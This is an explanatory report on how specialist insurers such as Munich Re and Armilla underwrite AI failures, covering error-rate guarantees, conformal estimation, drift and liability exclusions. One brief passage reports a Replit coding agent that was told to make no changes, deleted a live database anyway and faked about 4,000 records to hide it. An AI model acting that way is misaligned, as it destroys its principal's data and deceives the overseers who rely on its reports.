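# Specialist AI insurers: how they underwrite model failures, and whether their methods extend to catastrophic risk

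## How underwriting works and why AI losses needed their own policies

AI insurance pays for losses that AI systems cause. For example, a chatbot might promise a customer a refund that the company never offered, a coding assistant might delete a database, or a fraud detector might grow less accurate as conditions change from those in its training data. Few firms specialise in such cover, and most of them are new to it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) traces the business to 2018, when Munich Re, a German company best known for insuring other insurers, began to cover falls in model accuracy. Armilla followed in April 2025 with liability cover backed by part of the Lloyd's of London market, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly that July.

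The limits on AI policies are still modest. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put the highest on offer at $50 million. They expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes in which the most capable models cause losses above $50 billion, a thousand times that limit. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI cover and would benefit from the bigger market the paper argues for. It is unclear whether skill at pricing small losses helps with pricing enormous ones, and the answer depends on how underwriters work.

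### Insuring a thousand chatbots

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. For example, an insurer might cover a thousand firms, each running a customer-service chatbot with a 2% chance per year of a mistake that costs $110,000. Each firm pays an annual premium of $3,000. The policy has a deductible of $10,000, which is the part of a loss the firm pays itself, and a limit of $250,000, which is the most the insurer will pay. The insurer should expect twenty claims of $100,000 a year, or $2 million, against $3 million in premiums. The remaining $1 million goes to staff, commissions, profit and the cost of holding capital for bad years.

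No firm knows whether it will be one of the twenty, and the insurer doesn't need to know either, because it pools the firms' risks. If the mistakes are independent, the number of claims will be between about 11 and 29 in 95% of years, and claims will exceed premiums in only a little over 1% of years.

Suppose that half the firms check their chatbots carefully and run a 1% risk, while the other half run a 3% risk. A careful firm is paying $3,000 for cover that returns $1,000 on average, and it may well drop the policy. If every careful firm leaves, a problem known as adverse selection, the insurer is left with 500 careless firms that pay $1.5 million in premiums and make about $1.5 million in claims. Raising the price for everyone keeps the careful firms away, so the insurer has to tell the careful from the careless before it quotes. For AI, that means finding some way to examine the system.

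Moral hazard arises after the sale. A firm that expects the insurer to pay may stop having a person read the chatbot's replies, which raises its 1% risk. The deductible is there partly to discourage this, since the firm must pay part of any loss itself.

Policies also differ in whose loss they cover. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, and liability cover pays when the policyholder harms someone else, who then sues. The same event can lead to both kinds of claim. Trout and colleagues describe how a coding agent from the software company Replit, which had been told not to make any changes, deleted a live database and faked about 4,000 records to hide it. The business that owned the database suffered a first-party loss. If it sued Replit, Replit would want liability cover.

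### From broker to reinsurer

A company that wants insurance usually starts with a broker, who works for the buyer, describes the risk to insurers and collects quotes. The broker earns a commission or a fee and pays no claims. For an unusual risk, the broker may go to a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that underwrites and issues policies for insurers. The insurer's contract with the MGA limits the kinds of business it may write, the coverage limits it may offer and the prices it may charge, and the MGA makes its own decisions within those bounds. Trout and colleagues note that MGAs are common in young lines of business where ordinary insurers lack the technical staff, and AI is becoming one of these.

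Lloyd's is a marketplace with much the same arrangement under different names. Its capital is held in pools called syndicates, each of which accepts a share of a risk. An MGA authorized to write policies for syndicates is called a coverholder.

When one of the chatbot firms has its $110,000 loss, it bears the first $10,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $100,000. At Lloyd's, several syndicates would split that $100,000 in agreed shares. The MGA owes nothing unless it has agreed to take part of the losses. The insurer has often bought its own insurance from a reinsurer, either for one large risk or through a treaty covering a whole class of business. If a treaty passes on 40% of the insurer's share of every loss, the reinsurer pays the insurer $40,000. The reinsurer never deals with the chatbot firm and may know nothing about the chatbot, but it still influences what gets insured, because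 an insurer will hesitate to write business that no reinsurer wants to share.

So in much of AI insurance, the people who judge the model aren't risking their own money. An MGA on plain commission earns more by writing more policies. Insurers can respond by auditing the MGA, withdrawing its authority, or tying its commission to the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums (67% in the chatbot example).

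### What makes a risk insurable

Some risks suit this machinery better than others. Leung and colleagues take eight criteria that Berliner set out in 1982 and compress them into six:

1. Losses happen by chance.
2. The insurer can estimate how often they will come and how large they will be.
3. They are independent of each other.
4. The largest possible loss has a ceiling.
5. The premium is one that the buyer will pay and the insurer can live on.
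6. The policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose or grow careless because of the cover.

Each of these is a matter of degree. Insurability is a spectrum, according to Trout and colleagues, and depends partly on an insurer's appetite for risk.

AI losses meet some of the conditions on the list better than others. The requirement that losses happen by chance is rarely a problem. When a model fluently states a falsehood (a "hallucination"), that is an accident in the relevant sense, like a kitchen fire. Lying to investors about what a company's AI can do is deliberate, and insurers have long refused to pay for deliberate acts, so they need no new ideas there. A limit caps the payout on any one policy. Independence is harder to meet, since many businesses build on the same few models and one fault could affect all of them at once.

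Underwriters have the most work to do on estimation. They usually estimate future claims from past ones, and AI has few past claims. The systems also change quickly. By the figure Trout and colleagues use, the length of task that an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, so a claim from two years ago concerns a rather different product. To find out whether AI is getting safer per unit of use, they compared an index of incidents with an index of usage. By 2025 the incident index had risen to about 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to about 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80%. That is encouraging, but the incident index mixes lawsuits with account bans and content-moderation notices, has only three annual data points, and doesn't measure the size of losses. Trout and colleagues also think the worst cases are getting larger, from an invented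 Air Canada refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. If rare, very large losses come to make up most of total losses, insurers must hold more capital for the same average loss, and premiums rise towards a level that buyers will refuse.

### Silent cover

For years, ordinary insurance policies didn't mention AI. A general liability policy covers a business when it injures someone or damages their property. If an AI system did the damage and the policy neither includes nor excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay. The industry calls this silent cover. The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives examples of policies that might cover such losses. A company that overstates its AI to investors may claim on its directors' and officers' policy. One that misuses biometric data may claim on its cyber, general liability or technology errors-and-omissions policy, the last of which covers faulty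 technology services. If a logistics platform fails and a supply chain stops, cyber or property insurance might cover the loss.

In each case, the insurer has taken on a risk it did not charge for, and it cannot see how much of that risk it holds. Trout and colleagues report an estimate from the broker Aon that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. They also quote the trade press as saying that portfolio managers "have no data" on the matter, so the 90% is better read as an informed guess than as a measurement.

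Insurers had already faced this problem with hacking. Policies written for fires and lawsuits turned out to cover it, which became expensive with the NotPetya malware in 2017. A 2019 Lloyd's bulletin required insurers to state clearly whether they covered cyber losses, and exclusions and dedicated cyber policies followed. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* casts doubt on whether the same approach will work for AI. Leung and colleagues suggest that this is because insurers usually had to ask whether a cyber event was part of some other loss, but with AI they have to ask whether it caused the loss, was the tool somebody used, was the product that failed, or was only in the background.

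### The exclusions

Lawsuits sped up insurers' move to exclude AI losses from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues count about 800 AI-related suits filed by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from the year before. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wordings that most US general liability insurers build on. It issued optional AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage from products and finished work.

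The exclusion's phrase "arising out of" is broad. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. The definition of generative AI is broad too. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", the trade association of US independent insurance agents, gives it as any machine-learning system trained on data that can create "content or responses". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, illustrates the insurers' worry with a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective goods, producing thousands of identical claims. The worry is fair, but courts will probably have to decide whether a pass-or-fail verdict on a part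 counts as a "response".

Several insurers wrote their own exclusions. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, and that Berkley's proposal would exclude any claim from any use of AI. Trout and colleagues add Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance to the list. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, finds the broadest wordings in directors' and officers' and employment policies, where some insurers have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions. It finds that cyber insurance remains the steadiest source of cover. A business can therefore hold several policies that each exclude a different part of the same AI failure.

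Regulators have mostly allowed the exclusions, though the published figures appear inconsistent. Trout and colleagues say that US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. That figure comes from the news site The Information, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* links it to requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the data firm Insuraviews reviewed filings from January 1 to April 21, 2026, and found that regulators had approved just over 41% and refused less than 1%. The rest were probably still awaiting a decision so soon after submission, in which case regulators had approved nearly every filing they had ruled on. Their reasons for the few refusals included overbroad wording and a missing definition of generative AI.

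### How far they had spread by late 2026

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, has the best count of generative-AI exclusions. Rosanes reports that the marketplace found 4,078 state-level records of them by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 already in force. Every state but Minnesota had at least one. The count leaves out nearly all insurers that operate outside the state filing system, so the exclusions are probably more widespread than it shows.

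However, insurers often file a form to have it available and then use it on a few risky accounts or on none, as the Big "I" warns its members, so filings don't show how many policies include the form. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) described the wording as widely used, while *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI. Both can be true, since thousands of policies are a small part of the American market.

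Insurers have commercial reasons to hold back from excluding AI. Insurance Insider observes that liability insurers are competing harder for business, and an insurer that excludes AI may lose the customer to a rival whose policy doesn't mention it. Brokers are also pushing back. Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Still, the trend toward exclusions is fairly clear. By November, they were spreading through errors-and-omissions policies as well as general liability, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

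Customers can't always buy separate cover for the losses that the exclusions remove. When ISO excluded cyber risks, separate cyber policies were already on sale. Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policies for contractors among insurers whose forms the states review. This gap gives specialist insurers an opening to sell affirmative cover, meaning policies that expressly include losses caused by AI.

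### What buyers want and what underwriters believe

The Geneva Association, an insurer-funded think tank, surveyed business leaders for a report in October 2025. Over 90% expressed a need for insurance against generative-AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. Trout and colleagues, who cite these figures without the sample size, say most of the demand comes from technology suppliers, investor-backed firms, and finance, law and medicine. The survey is decent evidence that businesses are worried but weak evidence that they will buy coverage, because respondents didn't have to commit to buying anything and a specialist policy may cost much more than a 10% increase in premiums.

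A second survey suggests that underwriters may be too relaxed. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that underwrite at Lloyd's, polled its members, and 94% of respondents were underwriters. Nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues, who again give no sample size, see a serious disconnect between this result and a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, in which one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

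The comparison is loose because "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", AI risk in general is a broader subject than autonomous agents, and Deloitte's respondents were not the Lloyd's policyholders. Underwriters may also have already turned away the worst applicants, though Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. More troublingly, many of the underwriters may have had no good basis for an opinion, because an insurer whose policies never mention AI has little reason to ask about it.

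## Munich Re's aiSure: insuring a measured error rate

Munich Re wrote its first AI policy in 2018, for an anti-fraud model. Its product, aiSure, pays when a model makes more errors than the policy allows. To make a claim, a customer needs a record of the model's predictions and the actual outcomes, but not a lawsuit or proof of negligence. For some models, insuring the error rate also makes up for the shortage of past claims. Credit-card fraud detectors face thousands of frauds a day, so an insurer can estimate their error rates quite well even if it has never paid a claim on one.

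### A slow start

aiSure found few takers at first, according to Banham (2022) in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*. Business picked up as more companies adopted machine learning, and in 2021 Munich Re formed a dedicated team. The idea was less new than it sounds. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at the insurer Mosaic, told The Royal Gazette in *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* that the early policies did not carry the AI label. Insurers have long covered companies for payments they owe under a contract, and a vendor that promises to compensate customers for a bad model owes just such a payment.

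In early 2024, Michael Berger, who then led the team, said in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024) that Munich Re was selling the cover through insurers in its own group. It has since brought in outside firms, and in February 2026 it announced a partnership with Mosaic, which offers policies of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026) reports that Mosaic's cyber specialists underwrite and sell the policies, while Munich Re supplies the technical foundation and works on the reinsurance.

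The partnership will test how well underwriters outside Munich Re can apply the method. As recently as October 2025, Munich Re's own data scientists were examining every model case by case. Peter Bärnreuther, one of the company's underwriters, told Deighan and Diesinger for *Insuring Non-Determinism* (2025) that the team was not yet in "production mode". Mosaic's cyber underwriters will need a procedure they can follow without a Munich Re data scientist's help.

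### Who suffers the loss

aiSure comes in three forms, which differ in who suffers the loss when the model fails.

In the vendor form, the company selling the model gives its customers a performance guarantee, which promises compensation if the model falls short of an agreed level of accuracy. A customer who finds a failure sends proof to the vendor, which pays the customer and claims the money back from Munich Re. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger that vendors bring in more business than corporate users do. Most are start-ups with no reputation yet, so the policy is partly a sales tool that shows customers a large insurer has examined the model and risked its own money on it. IT security is by far the biggest field, followed by renewable energy.

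A company can also insure a model that it uses itself. *Insuring Generative AI*, a Munich Re white paper, gives the example of a carmaker whose AI does the final quality check and lets substandard cars through. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a regional bank that replaces its property valuers with its own model. Munich Re pays for a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". This test could be hard to apply, because somebody has to work out what a valuer who never saw the house would have said. Comparing the model's valuation with the sale price is cruder but much easier to settle.

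The liability form covers lawsuits, such as one by rejected applicants who claim a university's admissions model discriminated against them. The size of the loss depends on both the number of errors the model makes and how a court judges them.

### From pipeline review to payout

Before measuring anything, Munich Re and the vendor agree on what the model will be used for. Berger told the research firm Emerj that the guarantee does not hold outside those uses. Munich Re's data scientists then review the vendor's whole process: where the data come from, whether people label them consistently, and how the vendor trains, tests, monitors and retrains the model. Bärnreuther puts particular weight on retraining. He wants to know whether, if something like Covid happened again, the team could update the model the next day.

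The next step is to choose a metric that reflects what the model's errors cost the customer. Overall accuracy is often a poor choice. If 100 of 10,000 transactions are fraudulent, a model that flags nothing is 99% accurate. The share of frauds caught is better, but a model can score perfectly on it by flagging every transaction, so the customer also needs a limit on false alarms. One Munich Re client, which makes fault-detection software for solar panels, guaranteed that its software would find every fault and raise no false alarms.

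Munich Re then estimates how much the metric will vary, because the average alone isn't enough. A model that errs 4% of the time every month and one that swings between 1% and 7% may have the same average, but only the second will break a monthly guarantee of 5%. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides by Munich Re actuary Prosiegel, lists the evidence used: stress tests, variation over time, variation between subsets of the data, and the outlook for the client's business. All of this requires past predictions matched to real outcomes.

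The threshold comes from that distribution. Bertram's examples include a valuation model accurate to within 10% of the sale price, a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects, and a fraud detector that catches 98% of frauds. Prosiegel compares the cover, which protects a vendor against more errors than expected, to reinsurance that protects an insurer against a worse loss ratio than expected. The solar guarantee went further by promising perfection, which makes every error a potential claim. Munich Re can insure such a promise too, at a higher price.

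A policy can pay from the first error or only once the error rate crosses the threshold, and Berger says the reason for the failure doesn't matter. Mosaic calls the structure "parametric-like", after insurance that pays when a measurement such as wind speed passes a set level, without anyone investigating the damage. The vendor locks each prediction before the outcome is known, which makes the record harder to change afterwards.

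Berger also told Emerj that the payout depends on the size of the shortfall, which reduces the temptation to exaggerate. A policy that paid $1 million as soon as the error rate passed 5% would give a claimant a strong reason to find one more error. If the policy instead paid $1,000 for each excess error, finding one more would add only $1,000 to the payout.

### Turning error counts into a failure rate

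For the estimation step, Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers readers to two papers that its staff wrote with university researchers. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) covers models that predict a number, such as a house price. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) covers models that choose a category, such as "fraud" or "not fraud".

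Both build on conformal prediction, a way of putting a margin around a model's output. For example, a model might be tested on 99 cases it did not see in training (the calibration set), which are then ranked from smallest error to largest. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to land at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. If that 90th error is $20,000, the prediction plus or minus $20,000 will contain the true price at least 90% of the time. The method is called "distribution-free" because it does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

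An insurer has the opposite problem. The policy already fixes the margin, and the insurer wants to know how often the truth will fall outside it. Singh and colleagues therefore run the method backwards. For each input, they look for the widest conformal range that fits inside the policy's margin, and take the failure rate that goes with it. They then average these rates over a sample of inputs. If the margin is the same for every case and the data have not shifted, the calculation reduces to a count:

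**estimated failure rate = (number of calibration errors at least as large as the margin) ÷ (n + 1)**

Here n is the number of calibration cases. With 80 such errors in 2,000 cases, the estimate is 80/2,001, or just under 4%. An underwriter could calculate that by hand, but the more elaborate method becomes useful when the margin varies from case to case or the mix of inputs changes.

Singh and colleagues prove that the true failure rate is no higher than *c* times the expected value of the estimate. For the version with a separate calibration set, *c* is 1. For a version that retrains the model many times, leaving out one case each time, *c* is 2, although in practice this version behaves as if *c* were about 1. The expected value is an average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. An underwriter has only one of them, and the estimate it gives may be too low.

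They tested the method on simulated data so that they could closely estimate the true failure rate. The quantity to predict averaged about 85, and a prediction counted as a failure if it was off by more than 10. Across four kinds of model and datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases, with 100 random splits of the data, the method overstated the failure rate on average, which is the safer error for an insurer. The version with a separate calibration set gave more scattered estimates than the others.

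A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so its errors have no size to rank. Ghandwani and colleagues rank cases by the model's own probabilities instead. If a model gives an image a 70% chance of being a cat, 20% a fox and 10% a dog, they add up the probabilities from the top of the list down to the correct answer. The score is 0.7 for a cat, 0.9 for a fox and 1.0 for a dog. For a new image, whose correct answer nobody has supplied, the score is simply the top probability, 0.7. The estimated chance of an error is then:

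**α = 1 − γ ÷ (n + 1)**

In this formula, γ is the position, counting up from the lowest, of the first calibration score at least as high as the new one. If γ is 1,900 out of 2,000, the estimated chance of an error is about 5%. Averaging these estimates over many images gives a failure rate for the model. But Ghandwani and colleagues have no proof that the estimate won't be too low. The cautious construction from the regression paper gave figures that were too pessimistic, so they loosened it and lost the guarantee.

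The paper compares its method with the models' raw probabilities and with standard techniques for correcting overconfidence on five image datasets. Its method generally did best on the three datasets with fewer categories, while histogram binning, which groups predictions by confidence and uses the error rate observed in each group, did best on the other two. The paper's method was conservative on all five. Isotonic regression, a more flexible relative of binning, was often accurate but mostly understated the risk.

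These results are encouraging, but the tested models had much higher error rates than the ones Munich Re insures. ResNet-50, a standard network, got about 24% of the ImageNet dataset wrong and 49% of CIFAR-100. An estimate that is off by one percentage point hardly matters for a model with a 49% error rate, but it could be half the risk for a fraud detector whose vendor promises it will miss no more than 2%. Overestimating the risk is also a problem, because vendors with good models will get quotes that are too high and go without cover.

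### Where drift breaks the assumptions

All of this assumes that next year's cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. (Statisticians use a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the cases would make no difference.) Drift breaks this assumption, and Prosiegel's slides distinguish two kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same, while in concept drift the right answer for a given input changes.

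Covariate shift is the easier problem. Imagine a fraud detector that errs on 2% of domestic payments and 10% of foreign ones. If foreign payments make up 10% of the calibration set, the overall error rate is 2.8%. If they make up 30% of payments in use, it rises to 4.4%, although the error rate for each type of payment hasn't changed. The remedy is to count each foreign case in the calibration set three times and each domestic case about 0.78 times, so that the set matches the mix of payments in use.

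Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulation. Under a strong shift, all the unweighted methods understated the risk, while the weighted ones on average did not. But the simulation assumed the correct weights were known, and the weighted estimates varied widely when the shift was large. An insurer that sets a price in January does not know what share of payments will be foreign in September. It could recalculate during the year as new inputs arrive, since the method doesn't need the correct answers for them, but by then it has sold the policy. The guarantee also fails if new kinds of input appear, because there are no old cases of those kinds to reweight.

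No reweighting can fix concept drift. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger about a case that cost Munich Re money. A card-fraud model had learned that short-term hotel bookings were a reliable sign of fraud. During Covid lockdowns, honest customers began making the same kind of booking. The old data contained plenty of these bookings, but their labels no longer applied. False alarms and missed frauds both rose, and the client's team could not retrain the model quickly enough. Singh and colleagues leave arbitrary shifts to future work, and Ghandwani and colleagues say their method still needs extending to data drift, which they think affects most practical problems.

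### What chance costs and what drift costs

In a hypothetical example, a model errs on 80 of 2,000 test cases, or 4%. It will make 10,000 predictions during the year, and the policy pays $1,000 for each error beyond 500, or 5%. At an error rate of 4%, the insurer should expect 400 errors and no payout.

The true rate might be a little higher than 4%, though. A test on 2,000 cases leaves a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, or 44 errors in 10,000. Random variation during the year has a standard deviation of about 20 errors. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined standard deviation of 48 errors, so 500 errors is about 2.1 standard deviations above the expected 400. Using a bell curve, the chance of any payout is about 2%, and the expected payout is roughly $330.

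If there is also a 5% chance that drift lifts the error rate to 6%, the expected payout rises by about $5,000, because at that rate the model would make about 600 errors and the policy would pay $100,000. That is about fifteen times the $330 added by sampling uncertainty. If the vendor tested 8,000 cases and still found a 4% error rate, the $330 would fall to less than $10, but the $5,000 wouldn't change. The 5% is also a judgment about the world that no test of the model can supply, and if the right figure is 10%, drift adds $10,000.

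The balance depends on where the threshold sits:

| Policy pays for errors above | Expected payout from chance alone | Added by a 5% chance of drift to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about $330 | about $5,000 |
| 4.5% | about $3,700 | about $7,300 |
| 4% | about $19,000 | about $9,000 |

If the threshold is set at the tested error rate, random variation in errors costs more than drift. A vendor that offers a strict guarantee to impress customers will therefore make claims even in years without drift.

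Berger has described Munich Re losses from both causes. In one case, he told Risk & Insurance, a fraud-detection model happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data had contained, and its performance dropped. He attributed this to chance and said Munich Re means to take this kind of risk. In another, the relationship between inputs and outputs changed, and the client's monitoring and retraining did not catch up fast enough. Restoring performance took a couple of months, during which the client lost money on automated decisions. This may be the hotel-booking case that Bärnreuther says led to several small losses.

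Berger does not give the number or size of the claims, so we can't tell from his account whether drift has cost Munich Re more than chance has. An insurer may also struggle to tell the two apart after one bad quarter, because a run of difficult cases could be chance or the start of a lasting covariate shift.

Berger added that no loss had come from a mistake by a client's data scientists. The pipeline review may keep careless teams out. But a team that takes two months to notice and repair a failing model has arguably made a mistake, and Berger attributes that case to changed data. Munich Re protects itself mainly by examining how fast a team can retrain its model and by limiting policies to one year, after which it can reprice them. It also caps its total exposure to fraud models, since a new kind of attack could hit all of them at once.

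### A battery and a loan

TWAICE, a Munich company, estimates the health of electric-vehicle batteries. The usual way to check a battery is to remove it and test it, which is slow and expensive. TWAICE instead keeps a "digital twin", a simulation of the battery that it updates with operating data. In December 2022 it began to guarantee its analytics, with backing from a Munich Re subsidiary, as electrive's *Twaice issues new guarantee on battery analysis findings* (2022) reports. If its estimate of a battery's health is off by more than 2%, TWAICE pays the customer eight times what the customer paid for the analytics. (Carrier Management has it as eight times the price of the battery, which would be a far larger promise.)

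This is among the simplest forms of AI insurance. Anyone who doubts an estimate can have the battery tested by an agreed method. The payout is a fixed multiple of a known fee, so Munich Re doesn't have to investigate what the error cost the customer. A customer who paid €500 gets €4,000, even if the error led to a much more expensive decision. Munich Re also pays only for errors that somebody finds, and many customers buy the software to avoid testing their batteries.

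MKIII, a start-up, sells credit unions a model that predicts which borrowers will default. According to Munich Re's *Case Study* of the company, the model uses more than 4,000 variables per borrower and was trained on over 5 million loan records, and aiSure covers MKIII's losses from inaccurate predictions. Armilla has also evaluated and insured the model. Lucas reports in *AI makes mistakes?* that lenders on MKIII's platform together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions in cover, which MKIII said would let them make hundreds of millions in home loans. MKIII's co-founder Bryan Adler sees the main benefit as letting lenders hold less capital against the loans.

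Defaults caused by model error are hard to separate from other defaults. Lucas describes the cover as paying for "excess errors" by the model and excluding defaults caused by interest rates, economic shocks or changes in regulation. But Munich Re's *aiSure™* page lists data drift and "shifts in borrower behavior" among the things its cover for MKIII includes. The included and excluded causes overlap. Suppose the model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, but unemployment then rises and 5% do. The borrowers' behavior has shifted because of an economic shock. To settle a claim, someone would have to estimate how many of the extra defaults a good model should have predicted. That would also take time, because borrowers can default years after the model approves them.

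Barker, which values luxury goods that lenders accept as collateral, has a simpler arrangement. It pays the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers those payments. A sale gives a price to compare with the valuation, though after a forced sale in a weak market, the parties may still dispute who is responsible for the shortfall.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Munich Re insured its first large language model in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It insures generative AI by turning each new risk back into an error rate. Its white paper describes how this works for hallucinations. The vendor picks a single task, restricts the questions users may ask, and defines exactly what counts as a false answer. It then tests the model on a representative sample of those questions. The policy pays if the error rate later passes the agreed threshold and damage results. A chatbot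 limited to one airline's refund rules might qualify, but a general-purpose one would be nearly impossible to test this way.

Even on a narrow task, two people may disagree about whether an answer is false. An answer can be true but misleading, or correct except for a date that hardly matters. Suppose the policy from the earlier example covers 10,000 chatbot answers. If a strict reviewer marks 6% as false and a lenient one marks 4%, the insurer owes $100,000 under the first review and nothing under the second. That difference is as large as the one drift caused, even though the answers are the same. The contract therefore has to define an error before anyone starts counting.

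The white paper suggests that the test could accept different wordings of a correct answer by comparing the model's output with the expected output in the model's latent space, the numerical form in which it represents meaning. This handles paraphrases well but is less suited to checking facts, because "refunds within 30 days" and "refunds within 90 days" are likely to have very similar representations, and only one can be the airline's policy.

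Many generative products also run on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that the vendor cannot control. If an update makes that model worse, Munich Re may pause the guarantee, move the threshold, or change the fee. It may also pause the guarantee when it only expects performance to fall. These options protect Munich Re from sudden losses across every product built on the same model, but they leave the vendor with much of the drift risk, which is one of the main reasons to buy the cover.

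Bärnreuther says that to insure against copyright infringement, Munich Re tests a model to estimate the probability that it will infringe, and then pays for the loss and the legal fees if it does. The white paper proposes running a representative sample of prompts and counting the outputs that are too similar to a protected work, by an agreed measure. It also favors training methods such as one that limits how much any protected work can affect the model's output. But a court decides whether two images are "substantially similar", and it won't use the insurer's measure. Bärnreuther says it is hard to get enough data on when a court would find infringement.

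The size of the loss is just as uncertain. If one image in 10,000 is a near copy, a million images contain about 100 near copies. Perhaps no owner will notice, and there will be no claims. But 100 successful claims could cost up to $3 million before legal fees, using Munich Re's figure of up to $30,000 per infringement, or up to $15 million at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. The test can be used to estimate the number of near copies, but it is little help in predicting the total loss.

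In the white paper, Munich Re called copyright law too unsettled for full liability cover and proposed insuring against infringement under a narrower, agreed definition. Its FAQ now describes a broader policy that protects both vendors and users against lawsuits over output substantially similar to a protected work.

Discrimination poses a similar problem. Berger's team translates it into errors on a fairness metric, but there are many fairness metrics, and a model often cannot satisfy them all. A hiring model might select equal shares of men and women and still wrongly reject qualified women more often than qualified men. If the policy uses the selection rate, the model passes, but a rejected applicant can still sue over the other measure and win.

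Munich Re continues to work on these problems. Its *Generating content with AI* page lists research on conformal methods for language models that face unfamiliar data, and on prompts that steer models away from copying. The business still relied on older kinds of AI in October 2025, when Bärnreuther said IT security and fraud detection were already doing well. For generative AI, he said he was "hoping" for copyright and legal work.

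## Armilla, Lloyd's syndicates and liability cover for AI behaviour

Armilla, a managing general agent in Toronto, insures companies against lawsuits over what their AI systems do. A liability policy pays only after somebody claims harm, and the size of the loss then depends on lawyers, settlements and sometimes a judge. Under most of Munich Re's performance guarantees, by contrast, the parties agree on a metric, count the errors and work out the payment.

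Suppose an appliance maker's chatbot tells 1,000 customers that their two-year warranty lasts five years. A performance guarantee could pay for all 1,000 errors even if no customer asked for a repair, but a liability insurer pays nothing until customers make a claim. If all 1,000 sue over repairs that cost $300 each, the maker might owe them $300,000 and its own lawyers another $150,000. Even if the maker wins, it would probably still owe its lawyers. Testing the chatbot can show how often it misstates the warranty, but not how many customers will sue or what a court will decide.

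An ordinary technology errors-and-omissions (E&O) policy may cover little of the maker's loss. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, which offers Armilla's products, told the Financial Times that a $5 million policy of this kind might allow only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities (republished by Armilla as *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, 2025). Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* adds that these policies typically exclude liability that a vendor takes on by contract, such as a promise to cover its customers' losses. Lockton and Armilla both gain when buyers worry about such gaps, but the gaps are plausible.

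### From testing models to insuring them

An early profile by Lloyd's, *Armilla AI*, describes a firm that evaluated and audited other companies' AI and hoped to become a managing general agent (MGA). Armilla joined the Lloyd's Lab, the market's program for start-ups, where it designed a product warranty and a liability policy and persuaded syndicates to back them.

Armilla's warranty came before its liability cover and offered little protection. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024), a sample term sheet, names the customer who bought the AI model as the insured party and limits recovery to what that customer paid for the model in a year. The premium was 3% to 5% of the subscription. If 100 customers each paid $100,000 for a model, their premiums would total $300,000 to $500,000, enough for three to five full refunds before any expenses. Armilla also charged $10,000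 to $20,000 to assess the model. For one such customer, that was at least twice the premium, so the product made more sense for vendors that could spread the fee over many customers.

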